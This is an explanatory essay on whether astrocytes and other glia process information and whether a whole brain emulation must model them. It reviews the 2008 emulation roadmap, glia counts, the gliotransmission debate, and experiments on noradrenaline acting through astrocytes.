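# Glial cells and whole brain emulation: do glia compute, and must an emulation include them?

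## The question of glia in the 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would copy the workings of a particular brain in a computer model, closely enough for the model to behave as the original would. Plans for it usually start from neurons, the cells that carry electrical signals, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. The brain also contains several kinds of non-neuronal cells called glia, and it is unsettled whether an emulation must include them. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) discussed this in three paragraphs and one table row of *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They rated the need for glia "possible" and the difficulty of adding them "minor".

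### The cells and their numbers

Rudolf Virchow, a German pathologist, described glia more than 150 years ago, and for a long time they were thought to be connective glue. Unlike neurons, they are not electrically excitable, which made them hard to study, as *The ubiquitin proteasome system in glia and its role in neurodegenerative diseases* describes. There are three main kinds. Oligodendrocytes wrap axons, the long output fibres of neurons, in layers of a membrane called myelin, which speeds up the axons' signals. Microglia are the brain's immune cells. Astrocytes send fine branches around synapses and blood vessels and clear away ions and chemicals that active neurons leave behind. The argument over whether glia compute is mostly about astrocytes.

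For about half a century neuroscientists believed that the human brain held a trillion glial cells, ten for every neuron. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells*, traced how that figure arose and spread. The older microscope counts had never supported it, since they pointed to 40 to 130 billion glia, or about one per neuron. A newer method, the isotropic fractionator, gives fewer than 100 billion. Researchers turn brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, then stain a protein typical of neurons to distinguish their nuclei from those of other cells.

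The usual result is 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells, as given in *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024). Herculano-Houzel, who devised the counting method, estimates in BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* that around 20% of those other cells line blood vessels, which leaves somewhat fewer glia than neurons. These figures are imprecise. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the 86 billion comes from four male brains, that five female brains averaged 67 billion, and that the data support no range narrower than about 61 to 99 billion. A correction of that size would still not restore the old ratio of ten glia to each neuron.

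The ratio of glia to neurons varies by brain region and species. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (2026) reports 1.5 glia per neuron in a patch of human cortex and 0.4 in a patch of mouse cortex. Part of the gap may be regional, since the two patches have different functions, but it is still a reason for caution when applying results from mice to human brains. *Engineered 3D immuno-glial-neurovascular human miBrain model* (2025) gives estimates that astrocytes make up 19 to 40% of glia in the cortex. If that share held throughout the brain, which it may not, a human brain would contain very roughly 13 to 27 billion astrocytes, at most a third as many as its neurons.

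### What an emulation has to reproduce

Sandberg and Bostrom separate emulation from simulation. A simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. A footnote makes this exact. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, let f be the rule by which that state changes under inputs I, and let g be the rule that turns the state into outputs O:

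x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with state X and rule F simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Real brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so the footnote also gives a weaker standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's noise.

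The definition leaves open what belongs in x. Including every atom would omit nothing relevant, but it would be infeasible. Scale separation could allow a simpler model. When processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, speed or energy, the larger and slower ones can become insensitive to the details of the smaller and faster ones, so a simple summary of those details is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a computer, whose logic can be emulated bit by bit without modelling the currents in its chips. Turbulent fluid is their counterexample, because its small eddies keep affecting the large ones. They assume that the brain has a usable separation of scales somewhere between atoms and whole regions, and they accept that emulation would be infeasible without one.

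The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, participants favoured levels 4 to 6 for the detail an emulation would need. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, which concern protein complexes. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons with changing synapses. Level 5 adds electrical detail, including ion channels, voltages and ion concentrations, and level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters within small compartments. Glia appear in none of the descriptions. But astrocytes regulate ions and neurotransmitters, so a model at level 5 or 6 needs some account of what glia do even if it contains no glial cells.

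### The passage on glia

The three paragraphs on glia are in a section titled "Complications and exotica", between the growth of new neurons and the electrical fields around axons. Sandberg and Bostrom write that glia have traditionally been seen as supporting cells, but that recent results suggest "a fairly active role". In the results they cite, waves of calcium spread along networks of glia and affect nearby neurons. Glia can also excite or inhibit those neurons by releasing neurotransmitters, and chemicals from neurons alter the calcium inside glia. Sandberg and Bostrom take this to suggest an information-processing network integrated with the neurons, though they also mention a more modest possible role, regulating the local supply of energy and oxygen.

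If glial processing proves "significant and fine-grained", an emulation would have to treat glia like neurons, and its storage demands would grow by at least one order of magnitude. Computing demands would grow much less, because glial calcium changes over seconds or more, far more slowly than a neuron's spikes, so a computer could update it less often. The summary table's informal estimates rate the need to include glia as "possible" and the implementation problems as "minor". The table rates the need for signalling by diffusion through the fluid between cells as "somewhat likely", and for quantum computation as "very unlikely".

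Sandberg and Bostrom do not derive the storage figure, and their main storage table has no entry for glia. The factor of ten may come from the old ratio of ten glia to one neuron, which was still widely quoted in 2008, but they do not say so. With about one glial cell per neuron, and the same amount of data for each, storage would only double. A factor of ten or more could still be right if the fine branches of an astrocyte needed far more data than a neuron does, but that would need a separate argument. Treating a tenfold increase as minor is more reasonable than it looks, because they estimate from falling computer prices that an extra order of magnitude delays emulation by about five years.

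Glial calcium signals are slower than spikes, so glia take little computation to simulate, but their slowness doesn't justify leaving them out. Scale separation lets a modeller summarise only processes that are smaller or faster than the behaviour of interest. A slow variable may need only rare updates, but it has to be in the model unless it barely changes or something else in the model already determines it.

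### Needing glia and modelling them

Whether an emulation must include glia depends only on whether a simple function of neural activity could replace them in the model. People often confuse this question with whether the brain needs glia to function, or whether glia change what neurons do. A computer needs its power supply, and a faulty one will change what the computer does, but a software emulator of that computer does not include a power supply.

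In the notation above, the brain's state x can be split into a neural part n and a glial part a. If a stays constant, it can be written into the rule f as a fixed number. If recent neural activity fixes a, so that a = h(n) for some simple h, a modeller can replace a with h(n) and drop the glial part. The emulation must include a if a can differ between two brains whose neurons have the same state and recent history, and if that difference affects what the neurons do next.

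Potassium is a good test case. When a neuron fires, sodium flows in and potassium flows out, and the potassium collects in the narrow space between cells, where too much of it makes neurons fire too easily. The Nernst equation gives the voltage at which an ion's flow into and out of a cell balances. Tripling the potassium outside a cell shifts that voltage for potassium by about 29 millivolts. Astrocytes limit this buildup. Their thin branches that face synapses carry many potassium channels of a type called Kir4.1, as *Astrocyte–Neuron Networks* describes, and the excess potassium flows in through these channels and spreads from one astrocyte to the next.

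*Emerging Roles of Astrocyte Kir4.1 Channels* puts the normal level of extracellular potassium at 3 to 5 millimolar, with a ceiling of 10 to 12 even during a seizure. When potassium buffering breaks down, the level can reach 25 to 80, enough to set off waves of spreading depression, in which neurons lose their normal voltage and stop firing. *Down-Regulation of Astrocytic Kir4.1 Channels during the Audiogenic Epileptogenesis* summarises earlier work showing that mice whose astrocytes lack Kir4.1 develop poor coordination and epileptic symptoms and die early.

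Astrocytes also remove glutamate, the main chemical by which neurons excite one another. *The role of glutamate and glutamine metabolism and related transporters* (2024) reports that one transporter, GLT-1, carries out more than 90% of this removal and makes up about 1% of all the protein in the brain. Animals without GLT-1 have intractable epilepsy and die sooner.

So the brain cannot do without astrocytes, and their failure changes what neurons do in drastic ways. A modeller might leave them out all the same. Write G for the concentration of glutamate at a synapse and, leaving diffusion aside, let it change as

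dG/dt = release − V·G / (K + G)

where V is the maximum rate of uptake and K the concentration at which uptake runs at half that rate, which is 11 to 17 micromolar for the two astrocytic transporters in rats. The equation contains no astrocyte, only two constants. Potassium could have a similar term that pulls its concentration back towards the normal level.

Romanos, Benke and colleagues (2019), in *Differences in glutamate uptake between cortical regions impact neuronal NMDA receptor activation*, found that V varies with cortical region and activity. In the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, uptake slowed under sustained stimulation. In the frontal cortex, uptake capacity rose at higher stimulation frequencies, which kept glutamate from building up.

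The effects can be very local. *Astrocyte heterogeneity and interactions with local neural circuits* (2023) describes experiments with voltage sensors in which neural activity quickly changed the voltage of small patches of astrocyte branch, which reduced glutamate clearance and strengthened transmission between neurons. *K+ efflux through postsynaptic NMDA receptors suppresses local astrocytic glutamate uptake* (2022) traces one such effect to potassium leaving the receiving neuron, and finds that the astrocyte's voltage change slows glutamate uptake, rather than the potassium outside the cell as such.

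Individual astrocytes may differ as well. *Astrocyte Kir4.1 expression level territorially controls excitatory transmission in the brain* (2025) describes an experiment that raised Kir4.1 in some hippocampal astrocytes and observed the axons crossing their territories. At baseline potassium, the basic probability of glutamate release did not detectably change, but the response to the second of two quick pulses did. Injury also affects glutamate uptake. *Hippocampal circuit remodeling in post-traumatic epileptogenesis* (2026) cites an experiment in which uptake near damaged cortex was slow three days after the injury, when GLT-1 was scarce, and recovered within one to two weeks.

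A single constant V for the whole brain therefore looks too simple, but this doesn't yet mean that the model must include astrocytes. In most of these cases neural activity drives the change, so V could become a function of recent firing nearby. The Kir4.1 result instead requires a separate value for each astrocyte's territory, which a brain scan would have to supply. The obvious test is the one Sandberg and Bostrom recommend for simplifications in general, which is to run the detailed and simplified models and compare their behavior.

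### Three views of what glia do

The possible answers to this modelling question fall into three views. A neuroscientist who reports that astrocytes affect synapses does not thereby take a position on emulation. More than one view could be right, since the answer could differ between oligodendrocytes and astrocytes, or between brain regions.

On the support view, glia keep neurons working, and fixed values in the neuron model can stand in for them. This view is compatible with everything above about epilepsy and early death. It holds that a healthy brain keeps glial support steady, or adjusts it by rules that depend only on the neurons, so an emulation needs the right numbers and no glial cells. Myelin is perhaps the easiest case, because the model needs only the time a spike takes to travel along an axon and can leave out the oligodendrocyte that produces the myelin. However, neural activity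 reshapes myelin throughout life, and *The multicellular interplay of microglia in health and disease* links this to learning and memory, so an emulation meant to run for years might also need a rule to update those travel times.

On the modulator view, glia change neural activity slowly and over whole regions, and an emulation needs some slow glial variables. The best argument for this view is that if the state of a group of astrocytes depends on what happened a minute ago, and the neurons hold no equivalent record, that state can't be calculated from present neural activity. A model without it will then drift away from the original even if every synapse is right. The emulation might need only a few extra numbers per region. Much of the case depends on how astrocytes respond to noradrenaline, a chemical that the brain releases widely during arousal and surprise.

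On the fine-grained view, parts of single astrocytes act on particular synapses, so an emulation must model them in detail. This view rests on the idea of the tripartite synapse, which has three working parts: the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and an astrocyte. *Appraising the Role of Astrocytes as Suppliers of Neuronal Glutathione Precursors* (2023) describes neurotransmitters and other stimuli changing the calcium level inside the astrocyte, which then releases chemicals that alter the neurons' behaviour. If this happens synapse by synapse, a map of neurons and their connections leaves out part of the mechanism, and averaging over a region would erase the differences that carry the signal. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this case to require at least ten times the storage. The fine-grained view depends on the disputed claim that astrocytes in a living brain release these chemicals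 near enough to a particular synapse, and soon enough, to change what it does.

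## Whether astrocytes send signals to individual synapses

### The proposed loop

In the loop proposed for the tripartite synapse, an axon releases a transmitter, usually glutamate, and some of it binds to receptors on nearby astrocyte branches. Those receptors switch on an enzyme that makes a small molecule called IP3, which opens channels in the astrocyte's internal calcium store. The rise in calcium makes the astrocyte release a chemical such as glutamate or D-serine, which binds to receptors on the neurons and changes the strength of the synapse. Neuroscientists call this release gliotransmission. Savtchouk and Volterra (2018), in *Gliotransmission*, put its timescale at hundreds of milliseconds to several minutes, compared with a few milliseconds for ordinary synaptic transmission.

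The two best-studied versions of the last step are in the hippocampus, which the brain needs for forming memories, and both involve the NMDA receptor. This receptor opens only when it binds glutamate together with a second molecule, either D-serine or glycine. NMDA receptors on the receiving neuron can set off long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in a synapse's strength that neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of memory. In the hippocampal area CA1, astrocytes are proposed to control LTP by supplying the D-serine. In the dentate gyrus, another hippocampal area, some of the incoming axons also have NMDA receptors, and glutamate from astrocytes is proposed to make those axons more likely to release transmitter. Di Castro and Volterra (2021), in *Astrocyte control of the entorhinal cortex‐dentate gyrus circuit*, report this effect on the axons that carry spatial information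 but not on a neighbouring bundle, which lacks suitable receptors. So even defenders of the loop don't expect to find it at every synapse.

Few researchers dispute that astrocytes detect synaptic activity, but how finely they do so is less certain. In slices of dentate gyrus, Di Castro, Volterra and their colleagues saw two kinds of calcium event in astrocyte branches. The larger events spread over several micrometres, lasted a few seconds and depended on neurons firing. The smaller ones covered one to a few micrometres, lasted under a second and continued when a toxin stopped the firing. A drug that keeps axons from refilling their vesicles, the packets that hold transmitter, made the smaller events rarer, and a treatment that makes axons empty their vesicles made them more frequent. Di Castro and Volterra tentatively conclude that an astrocyte can respond to the tiny spontaneous releases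 of a single synapse, but say this needs more direct evidence. In hippocampal area CA3, another group had to stimulate axons several times before the astrocytes responded reliably.

### Opposite results in 2010

Most of the dispute is about whether astrocytes release anything in response. Two experiments published in 2010 tested this at the synapses between CA3 and CA1, with conflicting results.

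Henneberger and colleagues filled single astrocytes in hippocampal slices with a solution that held their calcium steady at 50 to 80 nanomolar. *d-Serine's Journey Between Stars and Synapses* recounts that NMDA receptors in each astrocyte's territory then responded more weakly and LTP was impaired. Adding D-serine to the slice restored both. LTP was also impaired when the experimenters filled an astrocyte with part of the tetanus toxin, which cuts proteins that vesicles need to release their contents. The fragment is too large to pass into neighbouring astrocytes, and LTP stayed normal in their territories.

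Agulhon, Fiacco and McCarthy (2010), in *Hippocampal Short- and Long-Term Plasticity Are Not Modulated by Astrocyte Ca2+ Signaling*, used two lines of genetically altered mice. In one, the astrocytes carried a foreign receptor, MrgA1, which let the experimenters raise calcium in astrocytes alone. The other lacked IP3R2, the IP3 receptor thought to produce nearly all astrocyte calcium signals. Neither raising astrocyte calcium nor removing IP3R2 affected synaptic transmission or plasticity.

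Both results could be right. Henneberger's solution binds calcium from any source, while deleting IP3R2 removes only one, so the calcium that matters for LTP might come from somewhere else. This doesn't explain why raising calcium through MrgA1 had no effect. Henneberger's result also doesn't show that astrocytes signal to individual synapses. The treatment weakened NMDA responses across a whole territory, and the rescue worked with D-serine spread through the entire slice. The result would be the same if an astrocyte maintained a general supply of D-serine at a level that depended on its calcium. An emulation might be able to represent this with one slowly changing number per astrocyte.

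Researchers also disagree about where the D-serine comes from. Fiacco and McCarthy cite evidence that it is in neurons rather than astrocytes. Abreu, Gomes and colleagues (2023), in *Astrocytes control hippocampal synaptic plasticity through the vesicular-dependent release of D-serine*, studied mice whose astrocytes had a defective vesicle-release protein and concluded that astrocytes release it. An earlier group had found the defective protein in these mice's neurons too, but later groups did not. *d-Cycloserine enhances the bidirectional range of NMDAR-dependent hippocampal synaptic plasticity* also concludes that astrocytes are the most likely source.

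### Behaviour without IP3R2

If astrocyte calcium controls synapses throughout the brain, losing most of it should change how an animal behaves. Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy (2014) tested this prediction in *Astrocyte IP3R2-dependent Ca2+ signaling is not a major modulator of neuronal pathways governing behavior*. They bred mice that lacked IP3R2 in 82% of hippocampal astrocytes and 90% of cortical ones. A mixture of three drugs raised calcium in 84 of 97 astrocytes from normal mice, but in only 2 of 63 from the altered mice.

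The altered mice behaved normally in tests of anxiety, depression-like behaviour, movement, coordination and startle. In the largest test, which measured memory, 46 altered mice and 53 normal ones learned equally well to find a platform hidden under water, and did so again after the experimenters moved it. This is good evidence against a large, general role for IP3R2 signals in those behaviours, but weaker evidence against gliotransmission itself, because Petravicz and colleagues measured calcium only in the cell bodies, far from most synapses. They also acknowledge that the deletion began early in development, so neurons could have compensated for it, though they think this unlikely.

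In *Astrocyte Store-Released Calcium Modulates Visual Cortex Synapse Development and Circuit Function*, Imrie, Mar and colleagues (2025) did find effects in mice that lacked IP3R2 in every cell. Excitatory synapses in the visual cortex matured poorly, light activated the neurons less, and the mice responded abnormally to an expanding dark disc that imitates an approaching predator. Petravicz and colleagues had avoided such mice because IP3R2 also works outside the brain, for example in the heart. Even if astrocytes caused all of these effects, the effects need not matter much for emulation, because a scan of an adult brain would already record the synapses that astrocytes had helped to shape. The model would need to include this process only if it had to keep developing.

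### The 2018 exchange

The two sides set out their cases together in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. In *Multiple Lines of Evidence Indicate That Gliotransmission Does Not Occur under Physiological Conditions*, Fiacco and McCarthy (2018) accept that experimenters can make astrocytes release transmitters, but object that the methods are crude: poking the cells, passing strong currents through them, freeing calcium or IP3 inside them, or bathing the tissue in drugs that act on many cell types. When experimenters stimulate only astrocytes, through the kind of receptor that would normally start the loop, they see no release. Fiacco and McCarthy add that calcium waves don't spread between astrocytes in healthy tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom had relied partly on such waves when they suggested that glia might form a processing network.

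Savtchouk and Volterra reply to four of the sceptics' arguments, and some of their replies have much better support than others.

Savtchouk and Volterra answer that the early experiments on IP3R2 mice looked for calcium in the wrong place. Later imaging supports this reply, since it found that many calcium signals in the fine branches survive the deletion. In their published response, Fiacco and McCarthy accept that some signals remain, but describe them as much fewer and weaker, and as probably coming from mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures. Both pairs cite the same 2015 experiment, the first to claim that local signals are largely independent of IP3R2 and the second to claim that the vast majority depend on it. The surviving signals make the negative result inconclusive, but they don't show that the signals make astrocytes release anything. Savtchouk and Volterra have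 better positive evidence from a different form of LTP, which depends on the transmitter acetylcholine and did disappear in mice without IP3R2.

A second dispute concerns the MrgA1 experiments. Savtchouk and Volterra object that the foreign receptor produced one steady calcium rise lasting minutes, whereas calcium in astrocytes naturally rises briefly and separately at many places. Imaging in awake mice confirms this natural pattern. Savtchouk and Volterra also cite an experiment in which oscillating calcium caused repeated glutamate release but a prolonged rise caused only one episode. On that basis, activating MrgA1 should cause little release, though not necessarily none. Fiacco and McCarthy point out in their printed response that the experiments supporting gliotransmission mostly used stimuli that were no more natural. This seems right to me, so the objection weakens much of the positive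 evidence as well as the negative result.

Other sceptics cited a 2013 finding that astrocytes nearly stop making mGluR5, a glutamate receptor, by adulthood. If mGluR5 starts the loop, gliotransmission might occur only in young brains. The reply is well supported on this point. Astrocytes have several other receptors that can start calcium signals, and experiments on adults have linked some of them to synaptic effects. In one experiment, removing the CB1 receptor from astrocytes altered plasticity and behaviour, while removing it from neurons did not. The 2013 measurements also covered only cell bodies, which account for no more than 3% of astrocyte calcium activity in awake adult mice.

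The last argument is that astrocytes seem not to express the genes for releasing glutamate. Neurons load glutamate into vesicles with transporters called VGLUTs, and surveys of gene activity found almost none of these in astrocytes. Savtchouk and Volterra respond that more sensitive methods find them at low levels, and that about ten vesicles at a release site could be enough. *Lack of Evidence for Vesicular Glutamate Transporter Expression in Mouse Astrocytes* warns that much of the positive evidence comes from antibodies, which may have stuck to the wrong proteins. Savtchouk and Volterra acknowledged in 2018 that their reply showed only that the negative surveys were inconclusive, and suggested that a proper test would need mice lacking VGLUTs in astrocytes alone.

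*Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* suggests a possible middle position, in which release requires both calcium and inflammatory molecules that healthy tissue may not supply in sufficient amounts. Di Castro and Volterra agree that release in the dentate gyrus requires one such molecule, TNFα, but they think the normal level is enough. In their account, the higher levels that come with infection cause uncontrolled glutamate release and impair memory.

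### Astrocytes that release glutamate

*Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS* (de Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues, 2023) reports the test that Savtchouk and Volterra, who were both on the team, had asked for. The team first combined eight datasets of gene activity in single mouse cells and sorted the hippocampal astrocytes into nine clusters. One cluster expressed the genes for VGLUT1 and for other proteins that neurons use to release glutamate. Human hippocampal data contained a matching group. If only a minority of astrocytes use these genes, surveys that average over many astrocytes could easily miss them.

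To test whether astrocytes release glutamate, De Ceglia and colleagues gave astrocytes in the dentate gyrus a sensor that glows when glutamate reaches the cell's surface, and an artificial receptor that responds to a designer drug. They blocked synaptic transmission so that neurons would not contribute glutamate, then applied six short puffs of the drug to each cell. Nine of 24 astrocytes responded reliably, with glutamate appearing at small hotspots in less than a second. In separate tests the drug raised calcium in every astrocyte, so a rise in calcium alone does not make an astrocyte release glutamate.

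When the astrocytes lacked VGLUT1, only 3 of 24 cells responded (the main text gives the total as 23), and they responded more weakly. The team repeated the test with a drug that acts on P2Y1, a receptor that astrocytes naturally have. Six of 18 normal cells responded, compared with none of the 20 cells without the receptor.

These numbers are small. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare such counts, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the VGLUT1 comparison and 0.007 for the P2Y1 one. Both values overstate the strength of the evidence, because the test treats the cells as independent and the P2Y1 cells came from two mice per group. The P2Y1 result is good evidence that the drug acts through astrocytes, but the VGLUT1 comparison, which tests whether the glutamate comes from vesicles, is weaker. Gene activity gives some further support. The team imaged 20 cells and then measured their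 gene activity. Classifying the cells by gene activity correctly identified 75% of the four responders and 88% of the 16 others.

All of these release tests used drugs, applied while the synapses were silent because glutamate from active neurons would have swamped the sensor. The tests therefore show that some astrocytes can release glutamate when driven by drugs, but not whether an ordinary burst of synaptic activity would have the same effect, or whether the glutamate goes back to the synapse that started the process. Similar experiments in the visual cortex of awake mice, also using drugs and synaptic blockers, found a few responding astrocytes too.

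The VGLUT deletion experiments avoid part of this problem because they did not involve stimulating astrocytes artificially. LTP in the dentate gyrus was weaker around an astrocyte without VGLUT1 than around a normal one about 200 micrometres away (16 slices, p = 0.044). Mice without astrocytic VGLUT1 learned to fear a place where they had received shocks, but showed less fear there a day later. In the substantia nigra, a region involved in movement, deleting the related transporter VGLUT2 from astrocytes increased the excitatory input to neurons, which suggests that astrocytic glutamate normally reduces it. De Ceglia and colleagues therefore have reasonable evidence that some astrocytes normally use these transporters to influence circuits, and that the direction of the influence depends on the circuit. However, permanently deleting a gene reveals little about timing, so a slow effect on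 many synapses at once could explain these results as well as a fast effect on one.

### Leaflets around synapses

The parts of an astrocyte nearest to synapses are thin sheets called leaflets, at most 250 nanometres across, which for a long time were too small for good calcium imaging. Benoit, Hristovska and colleagues (2025), in *Astrocytes functionally integrate multiple synapses via specialized leaflet domains*, combined three-dimensional electron microscopy with fast imaging of leaflets. They found that leaflets contain tiny calcium stores with IP3 receptors. Synaptic activity triggered calcium signals there through IP3R1, a different receptor from the one the knockout mice lacked.

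This finding bears on the argument over IP3R2. Petravicz and colleagues had assumed that IP3R2 was the only IP3 receptor in astrocytes, while Fiacco and McCarthy had thought that the signals that survived its deletion were probably mitochondrial. The leaflets contain no mitochondria, so at least some of the calcium closest to synapses seems to have another source, which deleting IP3R2 would leave in place. The finding also conflicts with earlier microscopy in *Astrocytic Coverage of Dendritic Spines, Dendritic Shafts, and Axonal Boutons in Hippocampal Neuropil*, which reported that leaflets had no internal structures and concluded that they could not release stored calcium.

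The leaflets wrap 90% of synapses in clusters and only 10% singly, which doesn't fit the simplest picture of a tripartite synapse, in which each synapse exchanges signals with an astrocyte separately. Channels often join neighbouring leaflets into larger domains, and small calcium signals that start in different places can merge into a larger, longer one. According to a University of Geneva press release, *Astrocytes, the unexpected conductors of brain networks*, a leaflet can combine signals from about ten neurons or more, and the calcium then promotes the release of substances that regulate the enclosed synapses. This last step is the one still disputed, and calcium imaging alone can't establish it.

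Some of the evidence on each side comes from researchers with a stake in the argument. Volterra helped lead the defence of gliotransmission in 2018 and worked on both the glutamate and the leaflet research, while McCarthy co-wrote the papers reporting negative results in 2010 and 2014. A laboratory with no stake could help most by firing a few identified axons, without drugs, and checking whether nearby astrocytes release anything that changes those axons' synapses.

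Even if the leaflets do send such signals, an emulation could replace the leaflets with a formula that adds up the recent activity of those ten or so neurons, provided nothing else affects the leaflets' calcium. The modeller would still need to know which synapses share a leaflet domain, and a connectome of neurons and synapses does not record that.

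## Whether astrocytes control brain states and store memories

Astrocytes could matter to an emulation without signalling to particular synapses, if they change how whole regions behave. Noradrenaline is the obvious place to look for such an effect. Much of it comes from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem neurons whose axons reach most of the brain. In May 2025, *Science* published three papers, on mice, zebrafish and fruit flies, in which noradrenaline or its insect equivalent acted through astrocytes. Neuroscientists had assumed for about eighty years that noradrenaline acted mainly on neurons.

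The mouse and zebrafish papers describe the same pathway. Noradrenaline binds to receptors on an astrocyte, calcium rises throughout the cell, and the astrocyte releases ATP, which carries energy inside cells but acts as a signal outside them. Enzymes between the cells convert the ATP to adenosine, which binds to receptors on neurons. In the mouse hippocampus, adenosine makes axons less likely to release transmitter.

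### Noradrenaline at mouse synapses

Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) recorded from the synapses between CA3 and CA1 in hippocampal slices for *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, the preprint of the mouse paper. Noradrenaline weakened these synapses, by about 23% in the controls for one experiment. At single synapses, transmission failed more often but successful responses were as large as before, so the change was in the sending axon. The team also used light pulses, one per second for ten minutes, to make locus coeruleus axons release their own noradrenaline. The synapses weakened modestly within 20 seconds, stayed at that level, and recovered within two minutes of the light going off.

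To find out which cells were responsible, Lefton and colleagues deleted the α1A noradrenaline receptor from one cell type at a time. Deleting it from neurons had no detectable effect, but deleting it from astrocytes abolished both their calcium response and the weakening of the synapses. A genetic test showed that the deletion was incomplete, with 46% of the receptor gene lost in the targeted neurons and 37% in the targeted astrocytes, so some neurons may have kept working receptors. This probably doesn't explain the lack of effect in neurons, since the smaller measured loss in astrocytes was enough to abolish both responses.

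Three ways of silencing astrocytes gave similar results: a protein fragment (iβARK) that stops receptors of this type from raising calcium, a pump that expels calcium from the cell, and a drug that disrupts the cell's calcium stores. With iβARK, the calcium response to noradrenaline fell by 75%, and noradrenaline weakened the synapses by only 4.8%, about a fifth of the normal effect. Lefton and colleagues think this remaining effect reflects incomplete silencing, but they accept that noradrenaline might produce 20 to 30% of the normal effect by acting on neurons directly. Their receptor deletions favour incomplete silencing.

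Blocking the A1 adenosine receptor, breaking down the adenosine, or removing an enzyme that produces it also eliminated the effect. Adenosine applied directly still weakened synapses in slices with silenced astrocytes, so the silencing had not damaged the neurons' ability to respond to adenosine.

The astrocyte is therefore a necessary link in these slices, but a model might still replace it with a slow function. Let N be the local noradrenaline level, S the strength of a synapse and S₀ its strength without noradrenaline:

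τ dA/dt = N − A, S = S₀(1 − kA)

Here A is a running average of recent noradrenaline, τ sets how quickly that average fades, and k sets how much it weakens the synapse. A τ of about 40 seconds would roughly fit the light experiment, since 95% of the effect would be gone after two minutes. The real relationship may not be linear, as Lefton and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether astrocyte calcium acts gradually or only above a threshold. A nonlinear function would take only slightly more computation.

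This replacement would fail if the astrocyte stored information that could not be worked out from recent noradrenaline levels, or if it acted differently on different synapses. The experiments in mouse slices showed no sign of either. The effect held steady for ten minutes and then faded, and its size did not depend on the initial properties of the synapses. However, most of the recordings summed the responses of many synapses, so they could have missed differences between neighbouring ones.

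Slice experiments also reveal little about how much the pathway matters in a living mouse. The α1A receptor raises calcium through IP3, so mice without IP3R2 in their astrocytes should lose much of this pathway. Petravicz and colleagues found that such mice behaved normally. Unless the mice compensated for the loss, the behaviours tested probably did not depend on the pathway. The best behavioural evidence comes from fish.

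### Zebrafish that stop swimming

Larval zebrafish swim along with a moving visual scene, which helps them hold their position in a current. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu and colleagues (2019) put the fish in a virtual reality where swimming had no visible effect. After a while the fish stopped swimming. Noradrenaline neurons in the hindbrain responded to the failed attempts, and as the failures accumulated, calcium built up in radial astroglia, which are similar to mammalian astrocytes.

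Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, used the same kind of test to study how the astroglia stop the swimming. They held each fish in gel with its tail free, above a pattern of moving stripes. When swimming no longer affected the stripes, the fish struggled harder at first and then stopped for tens of seconds. A drug that blocks α1 receptors reduced the time fish spent passive (14 treated fish against 16 controls, p = 0.0006) but left the struggling unchanged. Blocking β receptors instead reduced the struggling. Noradrenaline therefore seems to excite the fish quickly by one route and make them passive later through the astroglia.

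Fluorescent sensors showed that calcium rose in the astroglia during futile swims, and then ATP rose outside the cells. Both returned to normal over tens of seconds. Because the α1 blocker could have acted on other cells, the team also bred fish whose astroglia made a pump that expels calcium. These fish released less ATP and stayed passive for less time.

A 2012 experiment in other tissue attributed adenosine release to neurons rather than astrocytes. Chen and colleagues answer this by showing that activating astroglia still raised ATP when a drug blocked neural activity. They also detected the ATP in behaving fish without provoking its release with a drug. The glutamate experiments in mice lack evidence of this kind.

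Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, reduced passivity, as did a drug that blocks the last step in making adenosine from ATP. In these fish, adenosine acts mainly through the A2B receptor and excites neurons that suppress swimming, whereas in the mouse slices it acted through A1. So the same astrocyte signal can have different effects depending on the neurons' receptors. This need not complicate an emulation much, since a detailed neuron model would include those receptors anyway.

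The fish experiments do provide a history, since a fish that has just failed many times is closer to giving up than one that has failed once, and the calcium in its astroglia reflects this. But noradrenaline neurons signal each failure, so a running total of their firing could serve the same purpose as the calcium, perhaps with a longer τ than in the mouse slices. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* reports that destroying the noradrenaline neurons almost abolished the effect of low oxygen on the fast activity of both neurons and astroglia, which gives some support to the idea that the astroglia follow the noradrenaline neurons.

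On the evidence so far, an emulation of the fish would not need a separate astroglial variable for each synapse, because Chen and colleagues describe the astroglial response as widespread and quite synchronised. They suggest that local neural activity might adjust how sensitive the astroglia are to noradrenaline, but they did not test this. If it does, the replacement function would need a second input.

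### Changing responses in fruit flies

Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2024), in *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, found another way that an astrocyte's history can affect its responses. They used a toxin to stop neurons firing in the ventral nerve cord of fly larvae, the equivalent of a spinal cord. The astrocytes responded to tyramine and octopamine, the insect relatives of noradrenaline, but not to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA. About three minutes after a dose of tyramine, they responded to all four.

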